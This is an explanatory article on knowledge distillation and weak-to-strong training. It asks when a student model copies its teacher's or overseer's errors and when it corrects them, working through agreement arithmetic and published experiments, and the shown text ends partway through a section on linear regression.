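# Should a trained model copy its overseer or depart from it?

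## Teachers, students and two ways to score a student

In supervised machine learning, a model learns a task from examples with labels, which are answers supplied by a person or another model. Training adjusts the model until its outputs on those examples are close to the labels, and its developers then use it on new inputs. If the source of the labels makes mistakes, the model can repeat them or give correct answers instead.

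In screening for diabetic eye disease, for example, a doctor looks at a photograph of the retina and assigns one of five grades, from no disease to the most advanced form. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained neural networks on grades from 31 doctors. Different doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again later repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. Suppose a network trained on one doctor's grades calls a new image "moderate" and that doctor calls it "mild". The disagreement alone doesn't show whether the network avoided a slip of the doctor's, because it had learned the pattern behind thousands of grades, or missed a lesion that the doctor saw.

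A network can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, so the doctor isn't necessarily right when the two disagree. Guan and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits, for which the right answers are known. With correct training labels, their small network misread 1.01% of test images. When they gave each label a 50% chance of being replaced with a random wrong one, the error rose only to 2.29%, and with 80% of the labels wrong it was still only 8.23%. They note that this requires the errors to be random. A tired doctor's errors may be random, but a doctor who never learned to recognize a certain lesion makes errors that are not.

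The *student* is the model that learns from the labels, and the *teacher* is the model or person that supplied them in an experiment. An *overseer* is a person or system that provides labels to show a model what its developers want, and it may be wrong. To find out who was right about the "moderate" image, we need *trusted answers*, which are correct and independent of the overseer under test. For their final test, Guan and colleagues used grades that three retinal specialists had settled by discussion as the trusted answers.

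### What the training asks for

The doctor who writes "moderate" gives a hard label, a single answer. A neural network can give a soft label, a probability for every possible answer. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called knowledge distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that even the small probabilities are useful. A good image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and a student trained on those probabilities learns something about which things resemble each other. In their digit experiment, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels, it made 74.

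To bring out the small probabilities, Hinton and his co-authors used a *temperature*, T. A classifier first computes a raw score for each answer and then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Distillation divides every score by T before that step:

pⱼ = exp(vⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(vₖ/T)

Suppose the scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, barely different from a hard label. At T = 4 they are about 77%, 17% and 6%. The order stays the same, but the less likely answers now have enough probability to affect training.

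The student computes its own probabilities qⱼ at the same temperature, and training minimizes the distillation loss:

loss = −T² Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ

The sum is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. The gradients from the soft labels shrink as 1/T², so multiplying by T² keeps the labels' influence steady when the temperature changes. Many set-ups add a second term for the correct labels, where these exist. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, left that term out of their main experiments so that whatever the student learned could only have come from the teacher.

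Cross-entropy splits into two parts. One is the teacher's own uncertainty, which the student cannot change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ)

It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise, so the distillation loss is lowest when the student reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, mistakes included. If the teacher is confidently wrong about an image and the student is right, the student's loss on that image goes up.

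KL divergence is not symmetric. *Forward* KL, KL(p‖q), puts the teacher's probabilities first, and *reverse* KL, KL(q‖p), puts the student's first. Forward KL weights each mismatch by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes a student for nearly ruling out an answer to which the teacher gives substantial probability. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability, so it penalizes the student for favoring answers to which the teacher gives low probability, and penalizes it less for neglecting some that the teacher treats as possible. For example, if a teacher is split 51 to 49 between two answers and a student is split 99 to 1 toward the same answer the teacher favors, forward KL is about 1.57 (in natural logarithms) and reverse KL is about 0.62.

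Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, consider the choice between forward and reverse KL important when the teacher is weak. Forward KL pushes the student to reproduce all of the teacher's probabilities, including the unreliable small ones, whereas reverse KL lets it follow the answers the teacher is confident about. But both directions have the same optimum, a perfect copy, and according to Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, they lead to different students only where student and teacher differ significantly. That matters more than it used to, because distillation is now, in their words, a "core primitive" of language model training. In language models, the answers are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the student makes a new prediction for each token.

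### Equal teachers and weaker ones

Distillation is usually used to compress a large model into a small one, so it is unsurprising when the student falls short of its teacher. Two other arrangements are more useful for studying departures from the teacher's labels, because the student's size can't explain the departures in either one.

In *self-distillation* the student has the same architecture as the teacher and starts again from random weights. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, found that such students outperformed their teachers on both image and language tasks. Their students also trained on the correct labels, so the gain need not have come from the teacher's outputs alone. (Work on language models has since given the word a second meaning. In the methods that Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*,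 describe, one version of a model sees extra information, such as a worked solution, and teaches a version that does not.)

*Weak-to-strong training* puts the less capable model in the teacher's place. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised it at OpenAI as a stand-in for people who must supervise systems more capable than themselves. They first fine-tuned a small language model on correct answers and had it label a fresh set of examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. Finally they fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers instead, to find out how well it could do with good supervision, and called this result the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

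PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − teacher accuracy)

With a teacher at 60%, a ceiling at 90% and a student at 75%, PGR is 0.5. It is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, 1 if the student reaches the ceiling, and negative if the student does worse than the teacher. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) gives the same ratio using errors instead of accuracies. Both versions require correct answers, so researchers can compute PGR in experiments where the answers are known, but not for tasks that people cannot check.

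Burns and colleagues found a PGR above zero in nearly all of their settings. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates why this is puzzling with a student that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a teacher at 70%, and finishes at 75%. The paper's explanation is complementary knowledge, meaning that the student already knew things the teacher did not. Counting inputs shows why something like this must be true.

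### Counting corrections and errors

A student's *fidelity* is how closely its outputs match the teacher's on new inputs, and its *generalization* is how well it does against the correct answers. The usual measure of fidelity is *agreement*, the share of inputs on which teacher and student have the same top answer. Stanton and colleagues also report the average KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities. A student can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A teacher at 51 to 49 and a student at 49 to 51 have different top answers, though their probabilities are almost identical. The student at 99 to 1 in the earlier example has the same top answer as its teacher, but its probabilities are much further from the teacher's.

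Now take a set of test inputs with known correct answers. On some, teacher and student are both right. A *correction* is an input on which the teacher is wrong and the student right, and a *new error* is the reverse. Where both are wrong, they may give the same wrong answer, which is a *shared error*, or two different wrong answers. Nothing else can happen. The teacher's score is the inputs on which both are right plus the new errors, and the student's is the inputs on which both are right plus the corrections. Therefore

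student accuracy = teacher accuracy + corrections − new errors

with every term a share of all inputs. A student that always agrees with its teacher has no corrections and no new errors, so its accuracy is exactly the teacher's. Any improvement has to come from disagreement. Stanton and colleagues accordingly describe the student that beats its teacher in self-distillation as one that failed at distillation, and Burns and colleagues note that 100% agreement would mean a PGR of 0.

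Disagreement alone does not make a student better than its teacher. The same problem arises when engineers replace an old model with a new one. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call the new model's corrections "positive flips" and its new errors "negative flips". They trained the same image classifier twice from different random starting points. Both versions were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. Because the accuracies are equal, there must be as many corrections as new errors, and each can make up at most 5.2% of the images.

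Another of their experiments compared training a new model with and without distillation from an old one. Without distillation, the new model made new errors on 6.44% of images, and the two models' overall error rates (30.24% for the old, 30.29% for the new) imply that it corrected the old model's errors on 6.39%. With a form of distillation that gives more weight to images the old model got right, new errors fell to 2.35%. The new model's overall error rate was then 30.47%, which implies that corrections also fell, to 2.12%. Distillation made the new model a closer copy of the old one but barely changed its accuracy.

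Agreement also reveals something about shared errors. Teacher and student agree when both are right or when they share an error, and both can be right on no more inputs than the teacher gets right. If agreement is higher than the teacher's accuracy, the excess must consist of shared errors:

shared errors ≥ agreement − teacher accuracy

Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the weak teacher's accuracy, and concluded that their students were imitating some of its mistakes. Agreement minus accuracy gives the minimum share of inputs on which the student repeated the teacher's mistake. The true share is higher by exactly the share of new errors, because on those inputs the teacher was right and the student disagreed with it.

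### One example with 1,000 inputs

Suppose a teacher gets 800 of 1,000 inputs right, and its student agrees with it on 850 (85%) and disagrees on 150. Among those 150, only the student is right on 80, only the teacher is right on 50, and both are wrong in different ways on 20. The student's score is 800 + 80 − 50 = 830, or 83%. Of the teacher's 200 errors, the student corrects 80 and replaces 20 with different errors, which leaves 100 shared. The bound guarantees only 850 − 800 = 50 shared errors. The actual number is 50 higher because the student gets 50 inputs wrong that the teacher gets right.

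The same teacher and the same 150 disagreements are compatible with very different students:

| Corrections | New errors | Both wrong, differently | Student accuracy | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 50 |
| 80 | 50 | 20 | 83% | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 30 | 80% | 110 |
| 50 | 80 | 20 | 77% | 130 |
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 65% | 200 |

Agreement is 85% in every row. Someone who knows only that figure and the teacher's accuracy can tell that the student's accuracy is between 65% and 95%, but not whether the student is better or worse than its teacher. If the ceiling were 90%, the student with 80 corrections would have a PGR of 0.3, and the one with 50 corrections would have a PGR of −0.3.

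Knowing both the teacher's and the student's accuracy narrows down how many of their disagreements are corrections and how many are new errors. When there are only two possible answers, it gives the exact split, because two wrong answers are always the same and so one of the two must be right whenever they disagree. If the student disagrees with the teacher on 150 inputs and gets 30 more right overall, it must have made 90 corrections and 60 new errors. Burns and colleagues turned all their language benchmarks into two-answer tasks, so this arithmetic applies there. With more possible answers, the student and teacher can disagree and both be wrong, so the accuracies may not give the exact split.

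Two models' accuracies also limit how often they can agree, so higher fidelity can reflect higher accuracy rather than copying. Stanton and colleagues imagine three models trained independently, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs (the 55% that the first gets right, plus the 5% that the third gets wrong). The second and third must agree on at least 70%, simply because the second is right more often than the first. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) observes that two inaccurate models can also agree on every input.

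All of this assumes that somebody has the correct answers. Often the test labels come from the same kind of overseer as the training labels, so the published accuracy actually measures agreement with that kind of overseer. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, an October 2026 review of dental AI, looked at 44 studies of models that detect inflammation around the root tips of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference was a reading of the same image that the model saw, or the reviewers could not establish what it was. If a reading of the image missed a lesion, a model that spotted it would lose a point. Label errors also affect scores in a language task, deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that successive corrections to the test labels raised the scores of frontier language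 models by ten points.

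## Experiments in which students learn well but match their teachers poorly

A student with the same architecture as its teacher could copy it exactly, because it could have the same weights. In practice, students often fall well short of an exact match. Stanton and colleagues measured this gap, mostly on image datasets with known answers, and then tried to find out why it occurs.

### An easy task and a harder one

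The first experiments tested a case in which copying works. The teachers were LeNet-5 networks, which are small networks that read handwritten digits, trained on only 200 images from the MNIST dataset. They got 84% to 86% of test images right. Training on all 60,000 images would have made them over 99% accurate, leaving little room for their students to differ from them. Students of the same design then learned from the teacher's soft labels for all 60,000 images, and for up to 697,932 more from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student gave the teacher's top answer on over 99% of test images. Its accuracy also matched the teacher's, within the variation between training runs, even though it had trained on hundreds of thousands more images.

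The result was different for ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. No more photographs from the same source were available, so Stanton and colleagues added synthetic ones from an image generator. As they added more, the student agreed with its teacher on more of the test images, but agreement stayed below 80% even with the largest set. The student was more accurate than its teacher with few or no synthetic images, and its accuracy fell toward the teacher's as the set grew.

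They then replaced the single teacher with an ensemble of three ResNet-56 networks, averaging their probabilities. An ensemble is usually more accurate than any of its members, so the student could now become more accurate by matching its teacher more closely. Adding synthetic images now raised both fidelity and accuracy, but accuracy rose only slightly, and the student still fell well short of the ensemble on both measures.

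The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, and on IMDB, where the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative:

| Dataset | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
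| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

On both datasets, the student was more accurate than its teacher when the teacher was a single network, and less accurate when the teacher was an ensemble. IMDB reviews have only two possible labels, so these figures also show how often the student corrected its teacher and how often it made new errors. With a single network as the teacher, the student corrected 7.3% of reviews and made new errors on 6.3%. With an ensemble of five networks, corrections fell to 4.1% and new errors to 5.1%. The better teacher left fewer errors to correct, and the student's departures from it added more errors than they fixed.

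Fidelity can also rise with little benefit to the student's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Stanton and colleagues enlarged the teacher ensemble to as many as 12 networks. The ensemble became more accurate and the student agreed with it more, but the student's accuracy hardly improved beyond four networks. Larger ensembles were easier to copy, which is odd because one might expect their combined predictions to be more complicated. Stanton and colleagues tentatively suggest that averaging smooths the probabilities of the unlikely answers.

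Calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, is another reason besides accuracy to want a faithful copy. When the teacher was an ensemble, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated. A hospital that replaces a large model with a small one may care about the small model's calibration as much as its error rate.

### How much agreement comes from copying

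Competent models agree on many inputs, so 85% agreement with a teacher isn't enough to tell how much a student has copied. Stanton and colleagues therefore independently trained two teachers, A and B, distilled a student from each in the same way, and compared how often each student agreed with teacher A. B's student served as a control. It had never seen A's labels, so its agreement with A is the amount to expect from any student of that kind. Only the additional agreement from A's student reflects something learned from A in particular. For example, if A's student agreed with A on 85% of inputs and B's student agreed with A on 83%, the excess would be two percentage points.

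In many of the CIFAR-100 experiments, control students agreed with the teacher nearly as often as the students trained to copy it did. Most of the agreement therefore came from what all these models had in common, including their ability to classify the images and possibly some mistakes, since two teachers with the same design and training data tend to fail on some of the same images. So the control shows that the student learned little that a similar teacher wouldn't have taught it, though it may still have learned a lot from its own teacher.

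A simpler control is the same student trained without a teacher. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) used this control in particle physics, where the task is to decide whether a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, came from a top quark. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's for all 30 pairs of teacher and student, and on average it more than halved the KL divergence. Part of that could be because distillation usually made students more accurate too. But when two teachers disagreed on a jet that did not come from a top quark, a student was more likely to wrongly accept the jet if its own teacher did. General improvement can't explain why students of different teachers would err on different jets, so these students had learned something specific to their teachers.

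### Too small a student, or the wrong data

Stanton and colleagues considered several reasons for the low fidelity, and their results count against the most obvious one, that the student is too small to represent what the teacher does. Agreement was low even in self-distillation, where the student is the same size as the teacher. They also tried larger students, distilling ensembles of ResNet-20 networks into a ResNet-56 and ensembles of ResNet-56 networks into a ResNet-110. The first change improved fidelity a little, and the second improved only accuracy. Test agreement rose by two or three points at most, much less than one would expect if size were the main obstacle. Size does matter for very small students. In the jet study, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with about a thousand parameters ended up as far from its teacher with distillation as without it.

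The network's design did not explain the mismatch either. VGG-16, an older image classifier without the shortcut connections that define a ResNet, never exceeded 85% agreement with an ensemble of VGG-16 networks. The IMDB models, which were recurrent networks that read text, disagreed with their teachers on 9% to 14% of reviews.

Another possibility is that the student is trained on too few of the teacher's labels. Many different students can match a teacher on the training images and still differ from it, and from one another, on new ones. More images should rule some of them out. Stanton and colleagues tested this by altering the training images and having the teacher, an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks, label the altered versions. Standard random crops and horizontal flips gave 84.5% agreement on test images at a temperature of 4. The best method, which blends pairs of images, reached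 only about 86%. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers reduced both fidelity and accuracy. The settings that produced the most accurate students were different from those that produced the most faithful ones.

Students might also match their teachers poorly because they learn from the wrong labels. A teacher is usually almost 100% accurate and very confident on the images it was trained on, so its labels for those images give a student little information about how the teacher behaves on new ones. To test this, Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in half and trained the teachers on one half. Students that learned from the unseen half matched the teacher better on test images. But they were less accurate than students that learned from the half the teacher had seen, even though the teacher was an ensemble and a closer copy had plenty to gain from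 it. Students that learned from both halves combined better agreement with higher accuracy, but even the best agreement was only around 85%.

### Failing to match even the training data

Stanton and colleagues found that students often disagree with their teachers even on the training images, whereas all of the above assumes that they disagree only on new ones. With 50,000 synthetic images added to CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 student agreed with a teacher with the same architecture on only 95% of the images it had trained on. Rotating images, flipping them upside down or changing their colors lowered agreement to between 80% and 90%. With all three changes combined, agreement in self-distillation was only 60%.

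To study the problem in isolation, the researchers used a smaller network, ResNet-20, and distilled it into a student with the same architecture. They also changed its normalization step, BatchNorm, because it could make two networks with identical weights give different answers. After this change, a student with the teacher's weights would match it perfectly, so any mismatch meant that training had failed to find a solution known to exist.

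After 300 epochs (passes through the training images), the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of those images. After 5,000 epochs, far more than the 100 to 500 typically used for such networks, it agreed on 83.3%. Going from 1,000 epochs to 5,000 added only about two points. At that rate, a perfect match would take tens of thousands of epochs, if it came at all. Students trained with Adam, a popular alternative to the standard training method, matched the teacher less closely.

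They then gave the student a head start. Its starting weights θₛ were a mixture of the teacher's final weights θₜ and random weights θᵣ:

θₛ = λθₜ + (1 − λ)θᵣ

At λ = 0 the student starts from scratch, and at λ = 1 it starts as a perfect copy of the teacher. Up to λ = 0.25, the student still disagreed substantially with the teacher after training. At λ = 0.375, the training loss dropped to its lowest possible value and agreement jumped to nearly 100%.

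Such a sudden change suggests that the student had been getting stuck. The loss is like a landscape whose height depends on the student's weights, and training moves the student downhill. The teacher's weights lie at the bottom of one valley. A student that starts too far away descends into a different valley, where the loss is higher, and stays there. When Stanton and colleagues plotted slices of this landscape, the students with λ = 0 and λ = 0.25 had ended in separate valleys from the teacher, while the one with λ = 0.375 had ended in the teacher's.

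Starting students from the teacher's *initial* random weights did not make them agree with it more often. In ten trials, these students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students with fresh random weights, although their internal activity was slightly more like the teacher's. The head start worked because it contained part of what the teacher had already learned, which a student wouldn't normally have.

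The paper names optimization as a root cause of poor fidelity, and the evidence for ResNet-20 is hard to dispute. But optimization can't be the whole explanation for the larger networks. With only the standard crops and flips, ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training images and still disagreed with them on more than 15% of test images. More varied training images would do more to determine students' answers on new images, but they also make the teacher's labels harder to match. The student trained with all three alterations had the worst agreement on its training images, yet it agreed with the teacher on test images more often than some students that matched their training labels much better.

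The mismatches also follow a pattern. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared student and teacher confidence on individual images and sentences in more than 20 settings. In most settings, the student exaggerated its teacher's confidence levels, typically by being even less sure where the teacher was unsure. This also happened on training data and in self-distillation.

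In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) argue that distillation helps because it makes optimization easier. For a family of simple models that includes logistic regression, they prove that training with a teacher reaches a good student faster than training without one. This need not contradict the idea that distillation is hard to optimize, because Stanton and colleagues asked whether training reaches an exact copy of the teacher, not just a student that performs well. A teacher's labels could speed up the search for a good solution and still leave the student in a different valley of the loss landscape from the teacher.

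### Two studies that disagree about fidelity

Even if students rarely copy their teachers closely, those that copy more closely might still perform better. Two studies from 2025 compared many students and reached nearly opposite conclusions on this question.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models from the Qwen and Llama families, using teachers with 3 to 14 billion parameters and students with 0.5 to 7 billion. They used three methods: training the student on text the teacher had written, minimizing the reverse KL divergence, and a mixed method in which the student trains partly on its own text with the teacher's probabilities as a guide. They tested the students on 19 tasks in mathematics, commonsense reasoning and following instructions. Distillation helped the small students most. In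 mathematics, it raised the average score of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by up to about ten points, and that of the 7-billion-parameter one by 0.2.

They measured fidelity both as agreement on the final answer and as similarity between the student's and teacher's written working, which they call reasoning fidelity. They scored this similarity with BLEU, a machine translation score that counts overlapping sequences of words. They then calculated rank correlations between student performance and each measure. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the students in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations between performance and agreement ran from −0.63 to −0.09 on the six mathematics tasks and from −0.32 to 0.21 on the eight commonsense tasks. Only two of these fourteen were statistically significant, both negative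 and both in mathematics. The correlations between performance and reasoning fidelity ran from −0.25 to 0.30, and none was significant.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied the amount of training data instead. They trained a teacher on a full dataset, then trained pairs of otherwise identical students on a fraction of that amount. One student in each pair learned from the teacher's soft labels and the other from the correct answers. The distilled student's advantage was largest when data was scarce. On CIFAR-100, with a tenth of the data, it was 60.8% accurate, compared with 35.4% for the student trained on the correct answers. Softening the correct labels evenly, without a teacher, gained at most 0.6 points at any data size, so the benefit came from the information in the teacher's probabilities.

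They studied fidelity mainly in self-distillation and measured it by top-answer agreement, as Stanton and colleagues had. Across data sizes and datasets, distilled students' agreement with the teacher on test images correlated strongly with their accuracy and with their advantage over counterparts trained on labels, though agreement never reached 100%. They suggest revising the earlier conclusion because alignment with the teacher may drive much of the gain on small datasets.

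### What could explain the conflict

The biggest difference is how good the teacher was compared with its students. In the experiments of Lanzillotta and colleagues the teacher had usually seen far more data, so most students were well below it and had much to gain by moving closer. The accuracies on CIFAR-100 show this. The teacher there should be about 74.4% accurate, the score of a label-trained student with the same design and all the data. From that figure one can also work out the highest agreement each student could possibly have reached:

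| Share of the data | Label-trained accuracy | Distilled accuracy | Highest possible agreement, label-trained | Highest possible agreement, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% | 38% | 48% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% | 61% | 86% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% | 79% | 96% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% | 91% | 100% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% | 100% | 98% |

As the distilled student's accuracy rises from 22% to 70%, its maximum possible agreement with its teacher rises from 48% to 96%, so some correlation between accuracy and fidelity is built in. Lanzillotta and colleagues subtracted the label-trained twin's agreement in one comparison, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the twin is also less accurate and so has a lower maximum too. A control student with an independent teacher and the same amount of data would have better separated copying from competence.

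In the last row the student is more accurate than its teacher, so copying the teacher perfectly would lower its accuracy by two points. Stanton and colleagues described the same situation in self-distillation. The two sets of results are compatible if closeness to the teacher improves a student's accuracy until the student surpasses the teacher, and reduces it after that.

Ramesh and colleagues mixed these situations together. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the 14-billion-parameter teacher scored 96.2%, and its 7-billion-parameter student had already scored 96.8% before distillation. On AQuA, a harder set of algebra problems, the same teacher scored only 38.2%, so most of its answers weren't worth copying. (Two other students scored about 77% on AQuA after learning from teachers that scored 31% and 34%. Those scores look like errors, although one or two outliers have little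 effect on a rank correlation.)

They also pooled students of different sizes, which probably accounts for their most striking correlation, −0.63 on MultiArith. The paper labels the variable "performance" but, in discussing related results, treats it as improvement after distillation. Only that reading makes sense of the −0.83 correlation it reports between performance and student size on the same task, since larger students scored higher there. With reverse KL, the smallest student improved by 11 points to 87.2%, so it could agree with the 14-billion-parameter teacher on at most 91% of problems. The largest improved by 0.3 points to 97.2% and had to agree on at least 93%. Small students had more room to improve and, being less accurate, agreed with the teacher less often, which would produce a negative correlation even if closer copying helped every student.

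Testing a wide range of students can create a correlation between accuracy and agreement with the teacher, while testing a narrow range can hide one. Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, distilled ResNets on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten categories. Teachers and students were all between 94.7% and 95.4% accurate, and average agreement stayed between 95.3% and 95.6% in all eight combinations of teacher, student and method. Two combinations gained about 0.2 points of accuracy without any visible rise in agreement. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and differences this small could hardly reveal a correlation in either direction.

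The measures of fidelity also differ. Ramesh and colleagues describe a student that earned a high BLEU score by following its teacher's steps almost word for word, but got the answer wrong because it worked out 28 × 4 as 56. Another student reached the right answer by different steps and had low fidelity. Overlap in wording can therefore miss the error that makes an answer wrong. This overlap correlated only weakly with performance, but that doesn't mean the students ignored their teachers. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to a teacher's scores before distillation, one student's average in mathematics fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

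Whether better students match their teachers more closely depends on what the experimenter changes. Lanzillotta and colleagues found a positive correlation when they varied the amount of data. When they varied the temperature instead, students trained at higher temperatures were more accurate on test images but agreed less with the teacher on the training images.

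## How an imperfect copy can be more accurate than the original

Training pushes a student to copy its teacher exactly but usually falls short, so the student doesn't learn everything in the teacher's labels. The student ends up more accurate than its teacher if the missing part is mostly error, and less accurate if it is mostly correct information. Averaging over several labelers, limited training time, and limits on the functions the student can express can all filter the labels in this way. In small models, each filter is simple enough that one can show when it removes errors and when it removes correct information.

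### Averaging over several labelers

Suppose three labelers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With five such labelers, this rises to 83.7%.

A student that trains on all three labelers' answers can reproduce this vote without anyone counting votes. Where two labelers say yes and one says no, the student with the lowest loss gives "yes" a probability of two thirds. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 70% of the time, no better than a single labeler. If it always gives its most probable answer, it is right 78.4% of the time.

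Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a general version of this. They assumed that every labeler is equally likely to label any given input. Under this assumption, a student that perfectly learns the labelers' combined probabilities and samples from them scores the labelers' average, so it can't beat the best labeler. It may do so if it samples at a low temperature, which moves most of the probability to its top answer.

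The researchers tested this on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. None was given a board, the rules or any ratings. To estimate each model's rating, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. At high temperatures, they did not surpass the players they had learned from.

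This is probably because weak players make reasonable moves until they blunder, and each blunders in different ways. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of the weakest model from 1 to 0.001, its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and much of the gain came from relatively few positions. It chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

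The third model did not get past a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In support, they found that moves in the 1500 dataset were less varied than those in the other two. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only three datasets and only common positions, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

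A majority vote can't correct errors that all the labelers share. Suppose our three labelers all give the same wrong answer to 20% of the questions and are independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 76.6% of the time, and adding more labelers with the same blind spot could not raise that above 80%.

A majority vote can also be wrong when only a minority of labelers knows the right answer. If one labeler is a specialist who is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, their average accuracy is again 70%. The majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is better than the average but almost 11 percentage points worse than the specialist alone. In the eye-screening example, two doctors who never learned to recognize a lesion would outvote the one who did.

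With more than two possible answers, voting can work even when every labeler is usually wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on text generated by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its top answer. This worked because about 20 experts agreed on the right answer to each question, while the other 80 scattered their votes over many wrong ones. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, it was only about as accurate as a single expert.

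Real misconceptions are rarely so scattered, but Abreu and colleagues point out that a student can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose ten people share a misconception about a point of law and one lawyer knows the answer. If the lawyer writes about it 20 times as often as each of the others, the right answer appears in the training data twice as often as the misconception. In a second set of simulations, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and the student could still become highly accurate if there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects. For two experts, the paper proves that the student can do better than both only if the one who knows more about a topic tends to write more about it. If the people who write most about a subject know least about it, the same weighting spreads the misconception.

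Zhang and colleagues stress that averaging removes errors but is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. Abreu and colleagues describe how a model might find such solutions by combining facts from several sources. If one expert knows who someone's mother is and another knows where that woman was born, a model that has learned from both might be able to say where the person's mother was born, which neither expert could do alone.

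None of this explains self-distillation with a single teacher. A trained network always gives the same label to the same input, so its student has no differing labels for that input to average. The student can only average across different inputs, and how it does that depends on how it learns.

### Stopping before the copy is complete

Nagarajan and colleagues, who found that students exaggerate their teachers' confidence, traced the effect to the order in which gradient descent learns things. They worked it out for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of the input's features. The training inputs vary along different directions, some strongly and some weakly, and each direction has an eigenvalue λ that measures how strongly. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps, then after time t the model has fit this share of the labels' component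 in each direction:

1 − exp(−λt)

The share approaches 1 in every direction eventually, but it does so much sooner where λ is large. Now let a teacher train for time T on the original labels, and let a student train for time t on the teacher's outputs. The student can only fit what the teacher has already fit, so the factor applies twice:

(1 − exp(−λT)) × (1 − exp(−λt))

If two directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 and both models train for time 3, the teacher fits 1 − exp(−3) = 95% of the first direction and 1 − exp(−0.3) = 26% of the second. The student fits 95% of the teacher's 95%, or 90%, and 26% of the teacher's 26%, or 7%.

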